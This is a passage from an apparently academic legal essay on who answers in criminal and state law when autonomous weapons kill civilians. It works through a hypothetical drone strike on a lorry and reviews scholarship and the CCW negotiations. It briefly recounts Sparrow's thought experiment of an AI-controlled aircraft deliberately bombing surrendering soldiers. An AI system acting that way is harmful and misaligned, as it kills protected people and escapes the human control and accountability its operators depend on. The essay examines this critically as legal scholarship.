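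The law is less settled when someone fails to stop an attack. Suppose the drone hit the lorry after 20 minutes. The operator saw it happen and could have recalled the others, but let them search for another 70 minutes. Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, but the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. As people move from firing weapons to supervising them, Bo expects prosecutions to depend more and more on such omissions.

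### The accountability-gap argument

Critics of AWS have used these difficulties as an argument for banning the weapons. The classic version is moral, not legal. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, and there is no malfunction. Sparrow asked whom to try for the crime. His argument goes roughly like this:

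1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. Designers are not responsible for what a machine decides for itself.
3. The officer who sent the machine is not responsible for decisions that the officer could not control.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such machines in war.

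Sparrow defended the first premise as a matter of respect. He argued that we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that bereaved relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He said an army could insist on blaming the officer, but this would sometimes mean blaming officers for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

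Human Rights Watch argued that international law requires personal accountability for unlawful killings, both to deter them and to give victims justice. It said that a robot cannot be guilty of a crime, that operators and commanders would usually lack the necessary intent or knowledge, and that programmers and manufacturers would usually escape liability too. Its report therefore called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty made the same argument to delegates in Geneva in April 2016, in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and concluded that humans must always control the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks.

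### Which premises hold?

The premise about the machine is secure, and no government disputes it.

Sparrow's premises about designers and officers apply to a more advanced machine than the drones in the lorry case, one that acts on its own "desires", "beliefs" and "values" and revises them through experience. He wrote that weapons which merely find their own way to a target, or pursue it within limits, raise no new ethical questions. The drones go further because they also choose which vehicle to hit, but they choose by comparing sensor readings with a profile that people wrote. Others can examine what those people decided and blame them for it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow along these lines, treating responsibility as shared among members of the chain of command.

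Human Rights Watch's narrower premise is that officers who did not intend the harm would usually escape conviction. This is largely correct for the ICC but less certain in courts that accept recklessness. The organisation accepted that deliberate misuse would be a crime, and it never argued that nobody could be convicted. Its argument covered only weapons without meaningful human control, which excludes any weapon whose operator could effectively review and veto each strike. It said in 2015 that weapons without such control did not yet exist.

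Some military lawyers deny that a gap in criminal responsibility could arise when officers are careful. The American lawyer Charles Dunlap, whom McDougall quotes, argues that deploying a weapon that you expect to launch attacks unforeseeably is already a punishable breach. This argument works well for an officer who knows that the weapon is unpredictable. But the Rome Statute contains no crime of failing to take precautions, so the punishment would often have to come from national military law. McDougall adds that no software test can cover every situation. An autonomous weapon could pass its legal review, be used with every precaution, and still kill civilians in a way that nobody predicted. So a gap remains, though it is smaller than Human Rights Watch suggested.

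The weakest premise is that someone must answer for every unlawful death. Even Sparrow allowed that accidents happen in war, and objected only to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Applying his test would require knowing how often an AWS causes deaths for which nobody is to blame.

A Human Rights Watch report relied partly on the duty of states to prosecute war crimes. But it used "criminal acts" to mean acts that would be crimes if someone had committed them with intent. Without that intent there is no war crime, and so no duty to prosecute. McDougall calls the report's reasoning circular. The right to a remedy under human rights law, which the report also invoked, is broader, but an investigation and compensation can often satisfy it without a conviction.

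### McDougall's objection to the conclusion

McDougall mainly objects to the argument that states should ban a weapon because nobody could be convicted for its effects. States normally prohibit conduct first and make it a crime later, and this argument reverses that order. McDougall represented Australia in negotiations on new crimes for the ICC, where delegations looked for an existing prohibition before adding a weapon to the list. For example, the CCW prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, and states added their use to the Rome Statute in 2017. McDougall also argues that the same reasoning would justify banning human soldiers, which nobody proposes, because they too cause unlawful deaths for which nobody can be convicted.

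She also points out that states could close the gap by changing criminal law. Whether they should tolerate a residual risk to civilians is then a policy question, which criminal lawyers cannot settle.

This defeats the claim that a gap in criminal law is *sufficient* reason for a ban. Accountability still matters, because fear of punishment is one of the things that make officers careful. A weapon that removed that fear would weaken the rules that protect civilians, even if its use broke none of them. The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete, because a court can convict a soldier who murders prisoners. Sparrow's surrendering soldiers were the victims of a deliberate decision, and his point was that no one can be convicted for it if a machine replaces the soldier. McDougall concedes that states would find it exceedingly difficult to agree on new crimes, though she thinks a ban would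 be no easier.

### Mistakes that already go unpunished

*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a vehicle full of civilians, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions. If autonomous weapons eventually misidentify fewer targets than people do, there will be fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

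The record supports Heller's claim that the gap already exists. In October 2015, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody for a war crime because it judged the attack unintentional.

Heller's measure of the gap is open to question, though. If soldiers wrongly killed 100 civilians and courts convicted someone for ten of the deaths, 90 deaths would go without a conviction. If autonomous drones would instead wrongly kill 40 civilians and courts would convict nobody, that number would fall to 40, which is an improvement by Heller's measure, but the share of deaths without a conviction would rise from 90% to 100%, which is what troubles Human Rights Watch. Most civilians would presumably choose the drones,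 but they could also reasonably ask why an army that chose the safer weapon should answer for none of its errors.

Bo disputes this comparison. Armies usually combine AI with analysts, operators and commanders rather than using it to replace a soldier, so a mistake may begin with poor training data, continue with a misleading display, and end with a tired officer's approval. Few statistics exist on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's, and there is no agreement on how many errors are tolerable. Bo adds that a system's accuracy on a test sample may not indicate how it will perform in new circumstances. The lorry case is a simple example of this problem.

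Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that all of this is equally true of people. Armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, and no exercise can reproduce the fear of death. Developers can expose a machine to many more simulated battles than a soldier, because it needs no food, sleep or leave. Heller treats the comparison as an empirical question to be answered separately for each kind of combat, and places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

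The army in the lorry case could not have met that burden of proof, because it had no winter data to show that the drones would do at least as well as soldiers in snow. By Heller's own test, it should not have launched them. But the test covers only when an army may use a weapon, not what should happen to an officer who uses one without meeting it.

Bo focuses on that problem and objects to treating the gap as inevitable. She expects the law to move away from intent towards the risks that a user could foresee and understand. The lawyer Neha Jain has proposed a rule of this type, which McDougall discusses. It would punish a commander who authorises an AWS for an operation if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and their failure to notice it was a gross departure from reasonable care. A commander who sent the drones into snow without asking about the tests might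 well be guilty under Jain's rule.

A crime based on risk could also turn the operator into Elish's "moral crumple zone", because a prosecutor may find it easier to charge the person who launched the drones than the general who approved a winter campaign with summer data. Jain's focus on the authorising commander reduces that danger.

Jain's rule would still not cover a commander who asked about snow and received a wrong but convincing answer. To convict that commander, states would need a crime that requires no fault. Hin-Yan Liu, another lawyer whose work McDougall reviews, would make it a crime to introduce such weapons onto the battlefield at all. That would close the gap completely, but, as McDougall notes, it would amount to a ban on the weapons.

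## When is a state responsible for what its autonomous weapons do?

If the commander in the lorry case asked about snow and got a wrong but convincing answer, the commander is probably not guilty of a crime. The state may still be responsible for the nine deaths, because the law of state responsibility does not generally require any individual to have been at fault.

The rules on state responsibility are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the UN's International Law Commission. Lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is legally attributable to it (attribution) and violates one of its international obligations (breach). The articles contain the tests for attribution, but whether there was a breach depends on other law, here international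 humanitarian law.

### Soldiers, contractors and acts beyond orders

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own conduct, whatever the organ's rank or function. The armed forces are the standard example, so the rule covers the test officer, the commander and the operator in the lorry case. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the operator had widened the search area against orders, the state would still be responsible for the result.

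A private company's employees are not normally state organs. Their conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority, if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts what they did. Which of these applies matters when a contractor disobeys. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, points out that Article 7 does not extend to people who merely act under a state's direction or control. If a hired drone pilot ignored the army's limits, the state could argue that the conduct was the company's own.

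IHL has a broader rule for armed forces. Under the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven read this as including soldiers' private acts, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially. On his reading, a state would be responsible even if a soldier took a drone to settle a personal feud.

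### Who acts when nobody chose the lorry?

All these rules are about people. The Commission's commentary describes an act of the state as an action or omission by a human being or group, but in the lorry case no human being chose the lorry. J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel, two lawyers cited in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022), argued that a state might not be responsible for a fully autonomous machine that it does not directly and effectively control.

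Gaeta thinks the problem does not arise. However sophisticated, a weapon is a tool of the people who use it, and an attack that soldiers launch with it is the state's. She relies on the history of the articles. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer whose reports shaped them, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". On this view, a soldier's act belongs to the state because the soldier was performing a state function, and nobody has to prove that the soldier caused the breach.

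Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, does require a causal link. She argues that a state is responsible only if human conduct attributable to it caused or contributed to the breach, and she looks for that conduct in four situations:

- **The operator has real control**, for example when software helps a soldier recognise objects that the soldier can also see. The operator's conduct is enough.
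- **The system runs by itself once activated**, like an air defence gun in automatic mode. A few seconds to abort give the operator little influence, so the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.
- **The system recommends and the operator approves.** If the operator can't realistically assess the recommendations, attribution rests on the officers who chose to adopt and deploy the system.
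- **A future machine evolves beyond human control.** Here the link to any human might be too weak.

Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, because responsibility moves from operators to decision-makers. For the fourth situation, she considers treating the machine as an agent under the state's direction or control. She calls this problematic because it would suggest that machines can be independent agents, and she would rather keep humans in their role. Gaeta, however, presents this approach as Boutin's solution.

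Gaeta's better objection is that Boutin's idea of causation is inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an air defence gun is a sufficient cause when the gun fires by itself, it is hard to see why the decision to deploy a more sophisticated machine would not be. And if causation is that broad, it adds nothing to the test.

Gaeta and Boutin both conclude that the strike in the lorry case is the state's act, Gaeta because the state's soldiers launched the drones, and Boutin because the commander chose the mission and set the area, time and target type. Only the stricter view, that a human must have controlled the choice of the particular target, would free the state of responsibility. Under that view, strangely, an army could avoid responsibility for its mistakes by removing the operator who approves each strike. Also, no one doubts that a state is responsible for laying a landmine, although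 no soldier chooses who will step on it.

Attribution would be harder if no soldier had launched the drone. If an enemy hacked it and flew it into the lorry, the strike would probably be the enemy's act, and a claim against the army would have to rely on its failure to secure the drone.

Pacholska agrees that today's law attributes the strike through the commander, but worries that this could be unfair to the commander. Suppose a complex weapon passes its legal review, a commander uses it in the conditions for which the army tested it, and it fails anyway. To hold the state responsible, someone would have to find that the commander acted wrongly, and the commander could face discipline or trial. She therefore suggests that, if states ever field weapons that can rewrite their own rules, the law could treat those weapons as state agents. In a 1949 opinion, the International Court of Justice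 (ICJ) defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts", and Pacholska would extend this to objects. A post on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues against a similar proposal on the grounds that the articles on state responsibility use words such as "organs" and "entities" to identify the humans behind the conduct.

Even if a court accepted her proposal and treated the drone as the state's agent, it would still have to decide the more difficult question of whether the drone's mistake broke the law. IHL uses the standard of a reasonable commander, and nobody has worked out an equivalent standard for drones.

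### Mistake and malfunction

Even when a strike is attributed to a state, the state can argue that it was an accident and breached no legal obligation. According to Bo and colleagues, the United States told the GGE in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had said in 2017 that states remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunction. The Swiss statement covers only unlawful acts and does not specify when a malfunction makes an attack unlawful, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

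IHL has few rules that a state breaks merely because civilians died. Proportionality concerns the harm the attacker expected, and the duty of precautions requires only what is feasible. The prohibition on making civilians the object of attack is the main candidate for a stricter rule, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates it.

Some argue that an attacker can breach the ban on attacking civilians without intending to. Protocol I mentions wilfulness when it defines the grave breach of attacking civilians, but not in the basic prohibition, which suggests that the basic rule is objective. Gaeta takes this view. Pacholska leans the other way, though she describes the support for her view as modest. Under the military manuals of the United States and New Zealand, commanders are judged by what they honestly believed on the information available. In a 2017 case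 about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the English High Court described the rule as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians", though arguably only in passing.

Pacholska relies mainly on the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their 1998–2000 war and which was one of the few bodies to rule on state responsibility for breaches of IHL. In 2005 the Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but found that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct". It gave indiscriminate attacks as an example of unlawful conduct. The award therefore supports the view that a shell hitting a house is not automatically a breach, but it offers little defence for careless fire.

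Pacholska invents a case to show where carelessness begins. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach a military base, carrying machetes for protection. The base's automated defence system flags them as a threat, and the villagers ignore its lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, the sentries wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander orders the system to fire. She thinks there was no breach if nothing more was feasible. In the other version, the system fires without anyone checking. That breaches the rules on both precautions and distinction, because the army could have verified the target and did not.

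In the lorry case, the result depends on what went wrong and on which view of the prohibition is right:

| What lay behind the strike | Attacking civilians, if mistakes count | Attacking civilians, if only deliberate attacks count | Feasible precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander ignored a warning that snow might double the errors | Breach | No breach, but the attack may be indiscriminate | Probably a breach |
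| The commander never asked about snow, although the answer was available | Breach | No breach | Probably a breach |
| The test officer carelessly told the commander that snow made no difference | Breach | No breach | Disputed |
| Thorough winter tests found no problem, but an unusual load made the lorry look like a launcher | Breach | No breach | Probably no breach |
| A sound, well-maintained sensor broke in flight | Breach, unless force majeure excuses it | No breach | Probably no breach |

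The case of the careless test officer matters most for the families, because criminal law handles it worst. The commander made an honest mistake and the test officer did not intend to harm anyone, but both worked for the state, and a state should not be able to excuse one officer by pointing to another's carelessness. However, Bo and colleagues report that experts disagree about who owes the duty to take precautions. If only the commander who decides to attack owes it, the commander may have met it by reasonably relying on the test officer. If the whole group of people who prepare an attack owes it, the bad test counts against the state. The second reading fits state responsibility better, because the purpose of state responsibility is to judge the organisation. That reading also prevents an army from avoiding a breach by spreading the work across enough people.

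Actual disputes have mostly been about whether the attacker properly verified the target. The US military's own investigation of the attack on the Kunduz hospital found violations of the law of armed conflict, although the attack led to no war-crimes prosecution. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of flight MH17. The probable mistake about the aircraft's identity did not excuse Russia, because nobody had taken adequate steps to identify the target.

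The defence that a weapon malfunctioned also gets weaker each time a state uses it. UN experts investigating the war in Yemen found that the Saudi-led coalition's own investigators frequently blamed civilian deaths on "technical error", but that the coalition had apparently not changed its procedures in response. The experts said this raised significant concerns about the coalition's commitment to international humanitarian law.

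### Force majeure

A state that has breached an obligation can escape responsibility by proving force majeure. Under Article 23 of the UN General Assembly's text, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control must have made it materially impossible to comply. The defence fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) examines how each condition applies to autonomous weapons.

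Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction, but not a design failure, as force majeure. Gaeta doubts that states could easily meet the conditions for force majeure when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. In the lorry case, the defence would almost certainly fail. Snow in winter is not an unforeseen event, the army chose to test in summer, and it could have complied with the law by leaving the drones on the ground. It also accepted a known error rate of 2%, which looks very much like assuming a risk.

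The broken sensor is a better case for the defence, but the army would still have to explain why one broken part could send a drone into a lorry instead of making it abort. Even if the plea succeeded, the state might still owe compensation for material loss, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

### Due diligence

Some obligations require due diligence, which means that a state must make a proper effort but need not achieve a particular result. For example, common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, which includes taking measures to prevent violations. Other rules also require states to train their forces in IHL and provide legal advisers. A state can breach these duties before an autonomous weapon has hurt anyone, including while developing or buying it.

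In the lorry case, this would also let the families argue that, even if the commander did everything feasible on the day, the state had failed earlier by never teaching its officers what the drones could not do. *Responsabilidad internacional del Estado ante armas autónomas y ciberoperaciones* (2026), an article in the Peruvian journal *Agenda Internacional*, argues that looking at a weapon's whole life cycle can strengthen claims based on such omissions.

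Such claims are difficult to win. Bo and colleagues note that there is no clear measure of how much training or legal advice is enough. They also note that it is unsettled whether the duty to instruct soldiers in IHL extends to the technical limits of a particular weapon. States also rarely bring a claim over poor training alone, because it does not injure another state until something goes wrong.

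### Liability without a breach

Strict liability would avoid most of these arguments. The state would pay for harm its autonomous weapons caused, even if everyone had been careful and nobody had broken a rule. Boutin thinks states should discuss the idea, perhaps in the CCW, but that it would need new rules because the 2001 articles require a breach.

Space law offers a model for autonomous weapons. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground, so the injured state does not have to prove carelessness. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million in 1981.

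A similar rule would help the families in the lorry case, because they would still need evidence that the army's drone had hit the lorry, but not the test data or an expert on snow. It would also affect the decision to launch. With an expected 0.8 mistaken strikes per mission, the army would have to treat compensation as a normal cost of using the drones, and might find winter testing cheaper.

If a state had to pay for every civilian its autonomous drones killed but not for those its artillery killed lawfully, it might choose artillery even where drones would kill fewer people. The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons in 2016, and by 2022 she was arguing that states should pay for civilian harm in armed conflict more generally, whether or not the attack was lawful. This would remove the incentive to choose artillery, but it would cost states much more.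 Governments that would not accept the word "must" in a provision on investigations in September 2026 are unlikely to agree to it.

Even if states agree to strict liability, a state that owes compensation for a lawful activity can pay and continue the activity. A state that commits a wrongful act, by contrast, must stop it if it is continuing and may have to give assurances not to repeat the act. Strict liability would therefore work best alongside the rules on breach.

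### Who could bring a claim?

A strong legal case against a state may never reach a court. The 2001 articles allow an injured state to invoke another state's responsibility, and allow other states to do so when the obligation protects a collective interest or the international community as a whole. The families would usually need a government to take up their case, and it may have diplomatic reasons not to.

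The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that case. The United States, Russia, China and Israel do not accept its general jurisdiction, while India accepts it but excludes disputes connected with armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions contain no clause that sends disputes to the court. Even when a case begins, the states may settle before the court rules. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Iran sued at the ICJ, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled on whether the mistake was a breach. The United States paid the families without admitting liability.

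Foreign national courts usually cannot hear claims against the state either. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over crimes by German forces in the Second World War, and that the seriousness of the crimes made no difference. The families of the nine people in the lorry therefore could not expect to sue the army's state in their own country's courts, however clear the breach.

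Secrecy makes a claim harder to prove by any of these routes. Gaeta notes that states have no precise international duty to disclose how they conduct military operations, and warns of a second "black box" if the weapon's own workings are also opaque. Claims about feasible precautions suffer most, because they depend on what the army knew and what else it could have done. International judges can partly compensate for this. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the ICJ accepted that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when its opponent exclusively controls the territory where the events happened. A court could apply that reasoning to a drone's sensor records, but this would extend it beyond control of territory.

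### Coalitions and suppliers

Autonomous weapons often depend on more than one country. One ally may supply the drones, another the satellite images and a third the crew. Each state is responsible for its own conduct, but under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is also responsible if it knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act.

In Boutin's example, a state sends a partner AI-generated target suggestions that still need checking, and the partner attacks without adequate human approval and hits the wrong people. The supplier becomes responsible if it keeps sending suggestions after learning of this, for instance by seeing the same targeting mistakes recur. The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions may reach further, because it can apply even if the supplier only *should* have known. Lawyers disagree about whether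 Article 16 requires an intention to facilitate the breach. If it does, few allies would be responsible, since they normally want their partners to hit military targets.

Suppose an ally had supplied the drones in the lorry case. It would probably not be responsible for the first strike unless it knew about the problem with snow. If it then received pictures of the burnt lorry and sent twelve more drones for use in the same weather, the claim against it would be much stronger.

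Under a principle from the 1954 *Monetary Gold* case, the ICJ also will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. To find that the ally had assisted a wrongful act, the court would have to find that the army had committed one. The army's state could therefore block an Article 16 case against its ally by withholding consent. A claim that the ally had breached its own duty to ensure respect might avoid this problem, but only if the court could decide it without first ruling on the strike.

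### Why criminal responsibility is still needed

Some lawyers think state responsibility suits autonomous weapons better than individual liability does. Boutin, who thinks scholars have neglected state responsibility, cites Daniel Hammond as holding this view. She argues that states build, buy, regulate and deploy these systems, so responsibility should fall on the institution that can change them. State responsibility doesn't depend on finding one person who knew enough to be guilty, and it can apply before anyone is hurt.

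The lorry case supports this. The most useful response to the nine deaths would be to stop flying the drones in snow until someone has tested them in it, and to correct the software and the manual. Only the state can take these steps. Imprisoning the commander would change neither the software nor the winter error rate, and could let the army treat an institutional failure as one officer's mistake.

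But state responsibility is a poor answer to deliberate crimes. If an officer used the drones to kill villagers, the state's taxpayers would pay any compensation, and the officer might keep their job. In 1946, the Nuremberg judges gave the classic reason for punishing individuals: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Daniele Amoroso, cited by Boutin and Pacholska, favours individual over collective responsibility for autonomous weapons.

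Boutin, Pacholska, and Bo and colleagues all treat state and individual responsibility as complementary, and the 2001 articles on state responsibility expressly leave individual responsibility unaffected. An individual's acquittal therefore does not clear the state. If a court acquitted the commander because the test officer's assurance was convincing, the finding could help the families by suggesting that the fault lay elsewhere in the army.

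## Has the debate neglected responsibility beyond targeting?

In the lorry case, the legal argument centres on what the commander knew and could have checked at launch. Several lawyers and researchers think the whole debate on autonomous weapons focuses on the launch in the same way, and they are partly right. The December 2025 draft contains more paragraphs on designing, testing and reviewing weapons than on attacks, but most of those design, testing and review paragraphs are only recommendations. The draft has no paragraphs on prisoners or the wounded, and it leaves out software that recommends targets to people, which armies already use on a large scale.

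### Four complaints

One complaint is that governments affirm human responsibility without asking how anyone would assign it. Bo and colleagues distinguish the question of what people must do to use a weapon lawfully from the question of who answers for a violation and under which rules. In 2022 they found that the GGE had mostly addressed the first. Boulanin and Bo, in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, add that the group recognised state responsibility and criminal responsibility as the relevant law but discussed how they would apply "only superficially".

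They want states to draw up a scheme of responsibility that sets out who does what and when, and where each person's role starts and ends. For the drones in the lorry case, such a scheme might make the test officer responsible for listing the weather the tests covered, and the commander responsible for staying within that list. Investigators could then see quickly which of them had failed. The complaint still holds, because the GGE has produced nothing like this since 2022.

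Berenice Boutin thinks legal scholars have paid too little attention to whether a state has broken the law, compared with whether one of its officers can go to prison. The best-known works on the accountability gap support her view. Sparrow asked whom to try for a war crime, Human Rights Watch organised its 2015 report around criminal and civil liability, and McDougall's reply was mostly about criminal law. But the imbalance has shrunk. Bo and colleagues gave the two subjects a chapter each, and Pacholska, Gaeta and Boutin have since written at length on state responsibility. Her criticism now applies more to the negotiations than to the scholarship. The December 2025 draft requires states to ensure individual accountability, but mentions their own responsibility only in an opening sentence that also covers armed groups and individuals.

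Other researchers object that focusing on the moment of attack hides what happens before and after it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has made this point about procurement, when an army specifies how people will interact with a weapon and arranges the checks on it. UNODA (2026) lists SIPRI's briefing for delegates on the subject as a 50-minute side event. During the group's final session, by contrast, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran four workshops on scenarios of LAWS in use. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous* (2026) describes its scenarios as showing where armies could use these weapons "for targeting purposes". This is weak evidence of neglect, since a guide to weapons would be expected to depict strikes. Still, if a scenario begins with drones already in the air, readers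 could easily overlook an official who had signed a contract requiring tests only in summer.

The broadest complaint is that autonomous weapons have drawn attention away from the rest of military AI. In *The "Need" for Speed* (2024), the lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that decision-support systems are unregulated and that the speed they bring harms civilians. A SIPRI essay on the future of the talks reports the same argument but also warns of the drawbacks of widening them.

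### Counting the paragraphs

The complaint about the moment of attack is partly checkable. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS has 25 numbered paragraphs. Sorted by subject, whichever box they are in, they divide like this:

| Subject | Paragraphs | Of which only recommend ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and general law | 6 | 0 |
| Use in attack, including human control | 6 | 1 |
| Manufacture, design, review, testing and the rest of the life cycle | 8 | 6 |
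| Responsibility and accountability | 5 | 1 |

The count shows that delegates wrote about more than attacks, even if someone else might sort a paragraph or two differently. But the paragraphs on attacks are more strongly worded. Five of the six prohibit or require something, while six of the eight on the life cycle only make recommendations.

On 3 September 2026, the chair deleted one of the two stronger life-cycle paragraphs, under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to that day's United Nations transcript, Armenia regretted that the new version did not address transfers of these weapons or the risk of their diversion to others. The other paragraph required states to take the agreed rules into account in design and development. Human Rights Watch says the adopted report no longer mentions this requirement.

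The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became firmer. Reviews were a recommendation in December, but hours before the adoption in September, Türkiye listed the paragraph on them among those using "must", according to the UN transcript. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the chair also told the conference's preparatory committee that the life-cycle measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The final text therefore contains some firm language on checking and understanding a weapon during its life cycle, but it doesn't specify the legal consequences if a careless review contributes to nine deaths.

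### Surrender, the wounded and prisoners

The December draft twice names distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack but never mentions surrender, medical care or detention. The duties on these subjects still apply, because a general sentence in the draft allows armies to use LAWS only in accordance with IHL. Delegates did not work out what those duties would require of an autonomous weapon.

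Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and it prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An autonomous gun that fires at human shapes could breach the first rule because its software cannot recognise raised hands. The second rule raises a question about planning, because soldiers in a trench have nobody to surrender to if an army clears it with autonomous drones alone and gives the drones no way to hold fire or call a person.

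People can solve this problem if they plan for it. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. But people controlled the machines remotely and could see what the soldiers were doing.

After a battle, the parties must take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the wounded. The Second Geneva Convention has a similar rule for the shipwrecked. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat sinks an enemy vessel and then resumes its patrol, leaving thirty sailors in the water. The attack may have been lawful, but failing to report the survivors or send help would be a breach, and it could happen because nobody had written software to do either.

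Under the Third Geneva Convention, guards may use weapons against prisoners of war, including those trying to escape, only as an extreme measure and after a warning suited to the circumstances. A sentry gun that shoots whoever crosses a camp fence would breach this rule if it gave no warning. Much of the CCW's language would be a poor guide here, because shooting a prisoner is not an ordinary "attack" on an enemy, and no one should be weighing a prisoner's military value as a target.

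AI can also affect decisions about detention. In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), the American lawyer Ashley Deeks examined how armed forces might borrow algorithms from criminal justice to predict who is dangerous. If a review board kept a civilian detained because of an algorithm's score that the board could not explain, it would be hard to call the review genuine.

These duties are a good test of the complaint about early stages, because the crucial decision often comes long before anyone is hurt. If a patrol boat has no life rafts and no distress relay, its commander can truthfully say that few "possible measures" were available. The people who ordered the boat created that defence, perhaps without thinking about shipwrecked sailors at all. Their state could still be in breach, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that any of them intended the breach.

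### In defence of the CCW's focus

The CCW is a treaty on weapons, and states gave the GGE a mandate on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". SIPRI notes that some people read those words as broad enough to cover decision-support software, but warns that adding such software could reopen the definition of an autonomous weapon and take the group "back to square one". That fear is realistic, because the chair was still explaining the definition to delegates on the last afternoon.

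A group on autonomous weapons also has good reason to concentrate on attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of these weapons. An autonomous drone carries the same kind of warhead as other drones, and a prison camp needs rules whether or not it has a robot guard. The new element is that no person chose the lorry as a target, which led to the deaths of the nine civilians.

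This justifies focusing most of the rules on attacks, but it doesn't justify looking for responsibility only among the people present at one. The error with the lorry probably began at a test range in summer, so an inquiry that started with the launch would miss its origin.

Governments do discuss wider military AI elsewhere:

- The **REAIM summits** on responsible AI in the military domain began in the Netherlands in 2023 and continued in South Korea in 2024 and Spain in 2026.
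- The **Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI**, which the United States launched in 2023, is a set of voluntary commitments covering military AI in general.
- The **UN General Assembly's disarmament committee** adopted a resolution on military AI in 2024, alongside its separate resolutions on autonomous weapons.

These forums cover the technology that the CCW leaves out, but have done little to assign responsibility for it. The document from the South Korean summit repeats the CCW's formula that responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines. The American declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command and control, wording that also comes from the CCW. Neither sets out how to divide responsibility among an analyst, a software company and a commander. SIPRI points out that REAIM has no authority to make law, and support for its documents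 is patchy. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in Spain endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system for targeting typically combines data such as drone video, satellite images, phone locations and intercepted messages. It searches for patterns that its makers associate with military targets and gives an analyst a list of possible targets, sometimes each with a score. A person then approves or rejects each one.

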